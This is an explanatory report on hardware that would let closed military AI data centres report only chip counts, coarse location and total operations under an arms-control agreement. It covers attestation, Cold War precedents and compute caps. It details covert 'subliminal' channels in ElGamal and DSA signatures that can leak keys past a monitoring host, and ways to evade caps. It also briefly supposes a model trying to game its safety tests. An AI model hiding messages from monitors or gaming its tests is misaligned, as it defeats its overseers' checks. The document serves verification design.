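# Hardware that reports only total AI computing from military sites closed to inspectors

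## What would a closed military site report, and what would it keep secret?

An international agreement to limit AI development would need a way for each party to check on the others. Most proposals start with the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Military data centres are especially hard to check because few governments would let a rival's inspectors inside. One proposed solution is secure hardware, on the chips or around the cluster, that reports how many AI chips a site holds, roughly where they are and how many operations they have performed, but nothing about the models or the work being done. No state has publicly deployed such a system, and nobody appears to have published a complete design, though engineers have built some of the parts for other purposes.

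### Why agreements count computing

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI work, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centres. An operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. A modern AI chip can perform roughly a thousand trillion (10^15) operations every second. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on its training data. The total number of operations used in training is the usual measure of how much computing went into the model.

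Computing appeals to treaty drafters partly because anyone can copy the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, and hide the copies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to focus on computing: the most capable models need it, large installations are detectable, access to physical chips can be denied, computing comes in measurable units, and only a few companies have large amounts of it. The amount of computing used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

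Total computing is a weaker measure of a model's abilities than it used to be. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data) took 90–99% of all training computing and tracked a model's abilities fairly well. Developers now gain a good deal from later stages of training and from synthetic data, and current rules often don't count the computing used for these. Even so, the total indicates the scale of the work at a closed military site, which outsiders might otherwise know very little about.

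### Why military sites stay closed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates full monitoring. Its parties would move every cluster of AI chips above a small size into declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips are present and check what they are doing.

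A military base fits badly into that plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities as a separate measure, because physical inspection and chip tracking may both become much more difficult there and sensitive information is more likely to leak. An inspector who comes to count chips might also see the guards, the power supply and whatever is in the next room. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) gives the basic argument for sending in a device where a person may not go. People notice and remember what is around them, while programmers can write code that retains and transmits only what the job requires, and both sides can check every byte of that code.

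Lawmakers have often left the military out altogether. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity carries out the activity, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of *Article 2*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, justifies the exemption by citing the article of the Treaty on European Union that leaves national security to the member states, and the special character of defence policy, which is a matter for public international law. The Act regulates a market and was never meant as arms control, but an arms-control agreement could easily end up with a similar clause.

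An *excluded site* is a military data centre that an agreement exempts from routine inspection. The *host state* owns the site and physically controls everything in it. The *verifying state* is another party to the agreement, or its inspectorate, that still wants some information about the site.

If military sites were excluded entirely, the other parties would have no figure for the computing done there. Suppose an agreement limits large training runs but exempts the armed forces. A government could then move ten thousand chips from a monitored civilian centre to a base, and inspectors would have no record of their use after that. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that worry about models trained in unverified or secret facilities could keep a race between governments going out of sight, and that a state might let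 some of its chips "go missing" into a hidden data centre while keeping plausible deniability. Reports from excluded sites would help with the first worry only where the host state has declared the site, and would not help with undeclared data centres.

### How a device signs a reading

Getting a trustworthy number out of a place that nobody may enter calls for *attestation*: a statement signed with a secret key held in hardware, which a distant party can check. It relies on digital signatures, an old and well-tested part of cryptography. Keys come in pairs. The private key produces signatures; the public key lets anyone check them but is of no use in forging them. The exchange would go roughly like this:

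1. Before a chip enters the site, the manufacturer creates a key pair inside the hardware, and the private key never leaves it. The agreement's administrators write the chip's identity and public key into a register. It is now a *registered chip*.
2. When a report falls due, the verifying state sends a fresh random number.
3. The device joins the random number to its reading, for instance the operations it has counted since the last report, and signs the two together.
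4. The verifying state looks up the public key in the register and checks the signature against the reading it received and the random number it sent.

For random number *r* and reading *m*, the device returns *m* and a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "followed by". The verifying state accepts the reading if Verify(public key, *r* ‖ *m*, *s*) is true. The check fails if anyone changes a digit of *m* along the way, or if the host state resends last quarter's answer, whose signature covers an old *r*.

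A valid signature shows only that something holding the private key signed the message. If the host state has managed to extract the key, the signer could be a laptop. The signature also doesn't show that the reported number is correct, because a counter that misses half the operations will still produce a valid signature on the wrong number.

A large site holds thousands of chips, and separate readings from each would reveal a lot about how the site works. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that devices exchange signed readings among themselves and release only a more abstract claim, such as that a model took "less than *X* total FLOP" to train, without giving the exact figure. An excluded site could do the same for all its chips, releasing one signed total while keeping the detailed readings inside.

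### A sample report

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how little such a report need contain.

| Field | Illustrative entry | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 10,000 registered chips | Layout: the racks, the wiring, which chips work together |
| Coarse location | Inside an agreed region 200 km across | The address and the buildings |
| Operations in the period | 3.1 × 10^25 over 90 days | Models, data, code, users, and the timing of any job |

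A foreign analyst could use the first field to estimate how busy the site is. The *capacity ceiling* is the most operations a set of chips could perform in a period, which equals the number of chips times their peak speed times the length of the period. If each chip in the example peaks at 10^15 operations a second, the ceiling for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) is about 7.8 × 10^25. The reported total is 40% of that. The analyst would learn that the site is large and fairly busy, but not whether it was doing one long training run or answering many officers' questions with a finished model.

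How much the total conceals depends largely on the length of the reporting period. Daily totals would reveal a week when staff used more computing during a crisis, while a quarterly total would hide that week by combining it with twelve others.

Amodo calls the general principle structured transparency in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and withhold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, evaluation sets and unrelated details of the infrastructure. Amodo develops verification hardware, so it has an interest in the idea, but the principle is common in this field. The sample report applies it very strictly. It covers only computing capacity and location, two of the five kinds of thing that the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a system might verify.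 It leaves out whether AI systems follow declared protocols, what data went into them, and in which field their owners use them.

Pretraining loss, or how well a model compresses text before its later training, is one measure that would not fit in such a report. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use it to pace themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve and discussed the drawbacks. Unlike a total of operations, which describes only the machines, a loss figure describes a particular model, and the model is what a military most wants to keep secret.

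The three fields can still reveal sensitive information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds that transparency and security conflict most when basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could expose something else of strategic value. Quarterly chip counts show how fast an army is building up its AI, and armed forces may well object to that alone.

### Forgery and spying

Each side has good reason to distrust the device, and the reasons are opposite.

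The host state could forge the report. It controls the building, the power and the network, and it can work on the hardware for years without witnesses. It might extract a key and sign invented readings, feed the counter false signals, or run unregistered chips in the next hall. The verifying state could use the device to spy, because it would have electronics inside a rival's military site with permission to send messages out. The device might hold a backdoor, or it might use a *covert channel*, a way of hiding extra information in a message that appears to carry only what the parties agreed. If the sample report gave the operations total to all twenty-six digits, the last dozen could carry hidden information without anyone noticing.

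Reducing the risk of forgery tends to increase the risk of espionage, and vice versa. If the verifying state designs and builds the device, forgery becomes difficult and espionage becomes easy. If the host state builds it, the reverse is true. More detailed readings let the verifying state cross-check more figures, but also let it learn more about the site. A 2026 War on the Rocks article on American and Chinese monitoring argues that in arms control generally, every additional measure of assurance may expose secrets. The article therefore considers a modest agreement in which monitoring gives each side early warning of what the other is doing and neither accepts a cap.

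Such suspicion has precedents. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest either designing the hardware jointly, with a written justification for every choice, or passing everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ.

Existing technology is somewhat encouraging for protecting secrets, and less so for preventing forgery. Recent AI chips support confidential computing, which uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected mode of a commercial processor meant to keep out even the machine's operator. Harack describes a demonstration in which three willing partners, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them,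 without anyone seeing the others' data. Harack thinks such protection is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it against the United States or China, because its designers did not intend it to withstand a great power.

The UN brief mentions a cruder alternative: retrofitting data centres with power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and sign their own measurements. These instruments cannot verify anything inside the computation. That is a drawback for most kinds of verification but an advantage at an excluded site, because an instrument with no access to the model has far less to leak. Someone would still have to estimate the number of operations from electricity use.

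### Where the idea stands

ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the fullest account of hardware for this purpose, a three-part series published in April 2025 on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. In it, Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a *secure enclosure* with a *guarantee processor*. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor that monitors what goes in and out of the AI chip and signs statements about its use. The enclosure is a sealed housing that wipes the cryptographic keys if it detects an attempt to open it. The package is meant to do the job of a neutral inspector whom both sides trust, someone rival states have great difficulty finding. Its makers would publish the whole design for anyone to audit. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but concede that early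 versions may have to compromise on security.

In the third part, Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEG devices could also go into data centres for government or even military development projects, where verification might matter even more than at commercial facilities. They write that these centres could plausibly be entirely air-gapped, with no network connection to the outside, and release only "minimal, verifiable statements of compliance".

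That is one passage in a long report, and it does not specify what a statement would contain, how it would cross the air gap, or how the verifying state's random number would get in. A statement of compliance could be just a signed "yes", with no figure. Aarne and Petrie also go further than a totals-only report in one respect. They imagine data centres that keep verifiable records of most of what they do, so that a government could later prove to others that, say, a model had tried to game its safety tests. A device that only counts would not make such proof possible, but it would collect much less information about the work.

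Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call for tamper-resistant infrastructure to monitor computing in military AI development, but they give no design for it. The two work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and write in a personal capacity. Theirs is a position paper with a research agenda, and the call rests on a hypothesis they have yet to test, that more computing goes together with specific dangers more closely in military uses than in AI generally. They argue that the infrastructure could support an agreement only if research bears this out. A June 2026 Help Net Security article about the paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, described a monitoring scheme, limited to military AI, that would track how much computing each country uses, much as inspectors track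 nuclear material.

Fujimoto and Benz would apply computing limits only to the armed forces, which the AI Act exempts from the rules it sets for civilians. They would exempt everyone else because, they argue, rules for general-purpose AI threaten innovation, privacy and competitiveness.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, argues that coarse aggregates, such as the total operations used to train a model, are not enough to guard against covert AI development, and recommends capturing much more detailed evidence. This is a serious objection for any agreement with rules about what models may do. It has less force at an excluded site, where the realistic alternative to a total is often no information at all.

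Opinions on feasibility vary widely. Harack and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Among the experts behind the UN brief, views on hardware that would satisfy rival states ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, wrote in late November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

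Diplomats have so far focused on other issues. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). Counting chips or operations could not verify that promise, because it concerns how officers use their models.

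## Has a military ever planned to report a count without revealing the rest?

The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control, and it never went into service. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found a flaw in the system that any AI site sending out signed reports would also have to deal with.

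### The missile shell game

Ross Anderson describes the plan in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the 1,000 silos, and observers could not tell a loaded truck from an empty one. To destroy the missiles in a first strike, the Soviet Union would have had to hit every silo, which planners thought impractical. But the shuffling also meant the Soviets could not tell whether there were 100 missiles or 300.

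The proposed solution went roughly like this:

1. Each silo would get a sealed unit of a design that both governments had agreed, with a sensor to detect a missile, a transmitter, a Soviet-built cryptographic module and a self-destruct mechanism.
2. The Soviet side would send a query for each unit. Only the Americans would know which unit sat in which silo.
3. The unit would answer with a single bit, "missile" or "no missile", and sign it.
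4. The answer would travel to Moscow through an American monitoring station, whose staff could read it first.
5. Moscow would check the 1,000 signatures and count the "missile" answers. More than 100 would mean a violation.

The United States, as the host state, controlled the silos and every wire leading out of them. Without signatures, its technicians could have changed a "missile" message to "no missile" in transit. The Soviet Union therefore needed signatures that it could verify and the United States could not forge.

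A signature protects only the message, so it would not stop a crew from fooling the sensor. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) assumes a working sensor system and deals only with people who forge, alter or resend its data. The count could also miss a missile that was moved during the queries. If they took a week, a truck could carry a missile from a silo whose sensor had not yet reported to one already reported empty. And the count would cover only this field, so it would miss a missile in a warehouse elsewhere.

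### Hidden bits

The Americans had to be sure that each answer carried only one bit. Ten extra bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, enough to identify any silo in the field. If a unit could find out its own position and attach those ten bits to every "missile" answer, Moscow would learn where all 100 missiles were. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, points out that this could have helped a first strike. The shuffling was meant to prevent that. The ten bits could also be spread over five rounds of queries, with two extra bits in each answer.

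Letting the host read each message looked like a sufficient safeguard. In the arrangement that Simmons calls authentication without secrecy, the host holds a key that can decrypt messages but cannot produce them. With an older cipher, which used the same key to encrypt and decrypt, the verifying state could hand over the key only after each message had been sent, so the host had to trust the contents until then. Two-key cryptography let American staff decrypt an answer and check that it said "missile" and nothing else before sending it.

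Simmons discovered that a signature can carry hidden information even when the message it accompanies contains none. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a simple example. Suppose the unit secretly has two encryption keys, and the results of both decrypt to the same message, "missile". The host sees "missile" whichever key the unit uses, but one key stands for 0 and the other for 1. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts "missile" with each and checks which result matches the one that arrived. With four keys the unit could send two bits, and with 1,024 keys it could send ten. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*, a covert channel inside the part of a message that is supposed to prove where the message came from.

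In this kind of system, hiding bits in a message makes it easier to forge. If a message carries *a* bits of authentication, a forger who guesses at random succeeds with probability 2^−*a*. An earlier paper by Simmons, presented in 1983, showed that hiding *h* bits leaves only *a* − *h* bits of authentication. With 16 bits of authentication, a forger has one chance in 65,536. Hiding ten bits gives every message 1,024 acceptable versions and raises the forger's chance to one in 64. A verifying state that used the device to spy would therefore be easier for the host to deceive.

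Newer signature schemes largely removed this tradeoff, because their signed messages contained spare bits. Taher ElGamal proposed one in the mid-1980s in which a signed message is about three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, another third provides the authentication, and the last third serves neither purpose. Simmons showed how to fill that last third with a hidden message without weakening the authentication.

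The mathematics is short. Everyone knows a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The device has a secret key *x* and publishes *y* = *g*^*x* mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. To sign a message *M*, it picks a random number *k* and computes

*r* = *g*^*k* mod *p*  and  *s* = (*M* − *xr*)/*k* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone can check it by confirming that *g*^*M* equals *y*^*r* · *r*^*s* mod *p*. The check works for any suitable *k*, so it doesn't show whether the device chose *k* at random.

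A dishonest device can use this freedom in two ways. If its accomplice also knows *x*, the accomplice can solve the second equation for *k*, so *k* itself can be the hidden message. By 1998 Simmons put the capacity of the most popular schemes at a couple of hundred bits per signature. If the accomplice does not know *x*, the device can try different values of *k* until the last ten bits of *r* match the number it wants to send. This takes about a thousand tries, according to Anderson and colleagues, which is trivial for a computer.

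Sharing the key lets whoever can read the hidden messages also forge the sender's signature, a drawback that Simmons, in *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*, identified in all the subliminal channels known up to then. In the missile scheme, Moscow could have made up "missile" answers and accused the United States of cheating. One precaution is to have the device generate its own key after both sides have sealed it, so that no person ever sees the key. But a maliciously designed chip can leak even that key. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, describes how a chip could do this using the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American standard related to ElGamal's scheme. The chip hides 14 bits in each signature: ten bits of its 160-bit key, and four to show which of the key's 16 blocks they come from. At 10,000 tries a second, it needs less than two seconds for each signature.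 Since the chip picks blocks at random, its maker would collect the whole key after about 54 signatures on average. The device's owner could not prove the leak, even if they knew about it.

### Doubts about the story

Simmons published the full history some twenty years after the events, and parts of it are hard to match with other records. Retellings often link the plan to SALT II, the second treaty on limiting strategic arms, which they say would have limited the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on June 18, 1979, according to the US State Department, so its terms were still under negotiation in 1978. Sceptics also object that the treaty did not require such a cut.

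Simmons may have had the wrong missile in mind. A Defense Department paper from April 1979, *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options*, describes a plan to spread 200 missiles among 5,200 shelters. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, the version Carter finally approved had some 4,600 shelters for 200 MX missiles, which were newer and larger than the Minuteman. The US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) also names the MX as the missile for multiple shelters. But planners did study moving Minuteman missiles into such shelters, so Simmons could be describing an early variant. The cryptographic problem is the same for either missile, except that identifying one of 4,600 or 5,200 shelters takes 13 bits instead of ten.

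It is also unclear how far the plan got. Simmons's abstract says the United States was considering it, while Anderson and colleagues write that both countries had decided to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. Simmons wrote that the plan was abandoned because of cost, not because of the flaw. According to Anderson's chapter, a later missile treaty used sampling instead, letting the Russians name 20 silos that the Americans would uncover for Russian satellites to see.

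The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the protocol, reportedly replied to Simmons that the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. Cryptographers have since found several ways to prevent it, though none works completely.

### Closing the channel

The simplest remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the device can't hide information in its choice of signature. Anderson's chapter recommends RSA, an older signature method that has this property in its basic form, over DSA, which uses a random number *k*. The host must be able to check from outside the device that only one signature is valid. Some schemes require the device to derive *k* from the message by a fixed rule, but a host that holds only the public key cannot check whether the device followed the rule. Modern versions of RSA that add random padding again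 allow more than one valid signature for each message, so the device could hide information in them.

Another approach keeps the random number *k* but has both sides contribute to it. The device cannot choose *k* alone because it could hide a message there, and the host cannot choose it because anyone who knows *k* can work out the secret key and forge reports. In a protocol that Schneier describes, the device picks *k*′ and sends the host *u* = *g*^*k*′ mod *p*. The host picks *k*″ and sends it to the device. The device signs with *k* = *k*′*k*″ mod (*p* − 1), and the host checks that *u*^*k*″ mod *p* equals *r*. If it does, the device used the joint number, which the host never learns.

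In this protocol, the host sees *u* before it picks *k*″, so it can search for a *k*″ that puts its own message into the signature. Simmons also found this weakness and named it the Cuckoo's Channel. A longer, three-message exchange prevents it. The host also can't prove to outsiders that a signature is clean, because a record of the exchange would not convince them.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a more active role for the host, expressly for treaty verification. Simmons had illustrated subliminal channels with a warden who reads the letters two prisoners exchange. In Desmedt's version, the host is a warden who also changes the letters. The device sends its message openly and then proves that the message is genuine by answering random questions from the receiver. To begin the proof, the device sends a number *X*, which the host multiplies by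 a random number of its own before passing it on. When the device sends its answer *Y*, the host checks it and multiplies it by a matching factor. Because the factors match, the receiver's calculation still comes out right, but any pattern in *X* or *Y* is gone. The host can scramble the receiver's questions in a similar way, using a commitment (the cryptographic equivalent of a sealed envelope) to show that it fixed its own random bits in advance.

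The proof convinces only the party that takes part in the conversation, and only at the time, so Moscow could not have used it to convince the United Nations a year later. Desmedt also offered a version with lasting signatures but described it as less practical. Both versions need messages to go back and forth, which would be awkward at a military site with no outside connection.

Desmedt acknowledged that a device can still send one bit by making the protocol halt. The host would notice and could take the device away, and the receiver could not be sure that the device had caused the failure, but even one bit can be useful if sender and receiver have agreed on its meaning. A device can also send more bits by failing repeatedly. In the joint protocol, the device has *r* before it has to sign, so it can break down whenever the last bit of *r* is not the one it is meant to send, then wait for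 another attempt. On average, this takes one failure for each hidden bit. A strict limit on repeats would stop this, but some accidental faults would then leave gaps in the record, and the verifying state would have to wonder whether the host had caused them.

Desmedt also mentions that a device can send information by varying its radio signal or the exact timing of its messages. A host can block much of this by receiving each message, checking it and resending it at a fixed time with its own equipment. Information can also be hidden in the public key, but only a little, because the key stays the same.

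### From missiles to AI chips

The basic arrangement would suit an excluded site well. The host state reads every report before it leaves the site, in a format both sides agreed on in advance. Fourteen bits hidden in a report would be enough to identify one of 10,000 chips. Counting chips is especially similar to counting missiles, since each chip or missile is either present or absent.

AI sites hold short secrets that would be worth more than a chip's position. Anderson and colleagues note that even a slow subliminal channel can leak cryptographic keys, and a key of 256 bits might protect a whole model. Infrequent reports are less of a safeguard than they seem. As a rough illustration, take a device that signs one total every 90 days with a scheme like ElGamal's, and tries 10,000 values of *k* a second, the speed in Schneier's example. By the end of the quarter it has made about 8 × 10^10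 tries, enough to hide some 36 bits. Eight reports, or two years, would carry the whole key. A spy would still need a copy of the encrypted model, but a signature scheme with no free choice would avoid the problem at little cost. (It would do nothing about information hidden in the digits of the total.)

Computing is harder to report than missiles because the total accumulates over time. A silo sensor has to be right only when it is queried, but an operation counter has to be right continuously. If the counter stops for a week, the total for the quarter is wrong, and the next reading will not show the gap. The Russians could have checked a suspicious answer by asking to see the silo, but nobody can inspect last month's operations, so the verifying state would depend on records that the counter or another instrument made at the time.

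Another project that Simmons worked on, sealed earthquake sensors to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, is a better match in this respect. Anderson's chapter describes the sensors as sitting in a steel tube in a concrete-filled drill hole and able to detect most attempts to tamper with them. They would have produced about 10^8 bits of signed data a day. Engineers of the time therefore had a design for taking continuous measurements on a rival's territory, but it sent all the readings to the monitoring country. An excluded site would keep its readings and release only their sum, which the verifying state could not check against the readings.

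## What would a true total tell the other side?

Suppose the total is true, meaning that every chip at the site is registered, the device has counted every operation, and nobody has altered the sum. The total includes the operations in every training run, so no run can be larger than it. If an agreement forbids runs of 10^25 operations or more, and all the excluded chips together performed 6 × 10^24 in a quarter, then nobody carried out a whole forbidden run on them within that quarter. The verifying state can conclude this without knowing anything about the models.

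The total has to cover all of a state's excluded sites together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training could let several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips share one large training run. Two sites that each reported 6 × 10^24 operations could have shared a run of 1.2 × 10^25.

The cap and the counter also need the same definition of an operation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chips often repeat calculations during training because fetching a stored result can take longer than recalculating it. A raw count includes these repeats, while the usual estimates of a model's training computing leave them out. The raw count can therefore make a run look larger than it was, but never smaller, which suits the verifying state.

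A total above the forbidden size can't show whether a forbidden run took place. The 3.1 × 10^25 operations in the sample report could be one training run about three times the forbidden size, 3,100 runs of 10^22 operations each, or no training at all, only the use of finished models. A finished model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one of its adjustable internal numbers) for every word or part of a word it processes, so a model with 100 billion parameters could process about 150 trillion words and word parts with the same total.

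A high total can still be a reason to ask questions, for instance if a site that usually runs at 10% of its capacity suddenly reports 90%. For ambiguous signs like this, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, then investigating, then demanding a pause or imposing partial penalties. At an excluded site, investigators would have little evidence to examine.

### The capacity ceiling

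A chip count alone can sometimes rule out a forbidden run, because it fixes the site's capacity ceiling. For the sample site, that ceiling is 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Rearranging the formula for the ceiling gives the number of chips *n* that a run of size *F* needs: *n* = *F*/(*p* × *t*), where *p* is the chips' peak speed and *t* is the length of the period.

Performing 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 1,300 chips at peak speed, or 3,200 at 40% use. A site with 1,000 of these chips could not reach that total in 90 days, and the verifying state could work this out without an operation counter.

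As an illustration, this table applies the formula to chips that perform 10^15 operations a second without a break:

| Chips | Ceiling over 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2 years | 20 years | 198 years |
| 1,300 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9 days | 89 days | 2.4 years |
| 10,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

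Baker and colleagues report that chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak performance, depending on the work and the hardware, and that about 50% is common in training. A cautious verifying state would still base its calculations on peak performance, because a host state that wanted to cheat would try hard to use its chips efficiently.

A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A site that trained with 8-bit numbers would need only 650 of these chips instead of 1,300. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with this by counting operations both as 16-bit equivalents and as the actual number performed, and using the higher figure.

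### Runs that outlast a report

A patient host state could spread a training run over several reports. Developers routinely save a partly trained model and resume later, so a run of 10^25 operations could be split over four quarters at 2.5 × 10^24 each, far below a quarterly cap of 10^25. A host in more of a hurry could start in the middle of a quarter and do half the work before the quarter ends and half after.

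The remedy is a rolling total, which adds up the last several reports each time a new one arrives. To rule out runs of up to two years, the parties would have to add up nine quarterly reports rather than eight, because a two-year run that starts mid-quarter extends into a ninth quarter.

A longer window makes the same cap much stricter. Performing 10^25 operations takes about 1,300 chips running at peak speed for 90 days, but only about 160 for two years. But a longer window also counts more ordinary work. A site that used 1.5 × 10^24 operations a quarter to analyse images would stay well under a quarterly cap of 10^25 but exceed the same cap over nine quarters.

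The window does not need to go back forever, because very slow runs make little sense while methods are improving. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a host planning a four-year run would finish sooner by waiting two years, since the run would then take less than six months. A limited window protects the verifying state only if the cap falls as methods improve.

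### Capping chips, operations or both

A cap on chips is the simplest to check. It needs no operation counter, and it limits what a host can do between reports. But it has to count every chip as running at full speed, which penalises a site that uses its chips lightly. The cap should limit the chips' combined speed rather than their number, because otherwise the host could replace old chips with faster ones.

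A cap on operations lets the host keep a large reserve of chips for emergencies, but the verifying state then depends entirely on the counter and may learn of a violation too late. With 10,000 chips at peak speed, a host could start a run of 10^25 operations the day after one report and finish it eleven weeks before the next one.

Each cap makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Suppose an agreement forbids runs of 10^25 operations and allows a state's excluded sites 600 chips and 5 × 10^24 operations over nine quarterly reports. The chips could then average only about 12% of their peak speed. If the state put its entire allowance into one run and then broke the operations cap by running every chip at full speed for a quarter, it would add at most 4.7 × 10^24 operations. The run would total at most 9.7 × 10^24 operations when the next report fell due, just short of the forbidden size.

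That margin disappears if the host does part of the run elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one, as when a state combines unexplained computing in a known data centre with computing in a hidden one. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall limit. The caps in the example above would have to be lower still.

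The computing limits proposed for AI in general vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The largest training run these four would permit ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Two of them, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), set the limit at 10^27 but differ on speed. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit more than 10^19 operations a second, the speed of about 10,000 chips running at 10^15 each. At that speed, a run of 10^27 would take over three years. *Keep the Future Human* would allow ten times the speed, so the same run would take 116 days.

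### A limit of sixteen chips

The draft treaty on superintelligence has the lowest limits of the four. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Nobody counts operations in smaller clusters, because a prohibited run there would take too long. Using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The treaty also bars states from linking small clusters or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

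The treaty does not exempt military sites, but it allows inspectors to treat sensitive facilities differently, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security. Its notes say that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but that someone must still verify that their data centres are not doing dangerous AI work. The notes add that the agreement could weaken if states came to see the different treatment as unfair. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

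In practice, a total could prove compliance with this treaty only if the site were small or nearly idle. At peak speed, the 10,000 chips in the sample report perform 10^22 operations in 17 minutes and 10^24 in 28 hours. To stay below 10^24 for a whole quarter, they would have to average less than 1.3% of their peak speed. To stay below 10^22, they would have to average less than 0.013%.

### Are totals too coarse?

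The June 2026 working paper, which recommends capturing detailed evidence, makes a more general objection to totals. It argues that the total computing used to train a model, or the split between training and use, reveals little about whether a state is following the rules that rivals may want. Those rules might cover what a model is used for, what data it learned from, or whether it reasons in text that people can read. A total would not show, for example, that a model was trained on weapons designs, because that takes as many operations as training it on the same amount of text about cooking.

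This is right about rules on content, but not about a rule on size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says an operator can show that its chips are not taking part in a large training run either by showing that they are incapable of one or by accounting for so much of their time that too little remains. Accounting for time requires disclosing something about the work, while showing incapability does not. A low enough cap has the same effect as showing incapability, because every job that fits under it is too small to break the rule. To keep its work secret this way, the host state must give up all large-scale AI work at its excluded sites, including harmless work.

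The reply is weaker if small amounts of computing can be dangerous. *Mechanisms* expects substantial danger to come from using existing models or training them further, and Baker and colleagues doubt that a leading model must run at large scale to do harm. A low cap limits how much of this work an excluded site can do, but the host still chooses what the work is.

The verifying state would learn more if the total were split by purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing, and a military could in principle report training and use separately. But to check the split, a device would have to determine what each chip was doing, which a totals-only report is meant to avoid.

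### Why a fixed cap wears out

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes *F* operations today will take *F*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. A cap that stays at 10^25 operations therefore permits better and better models, and the parties would have to lower it to keep forbidding the same models.

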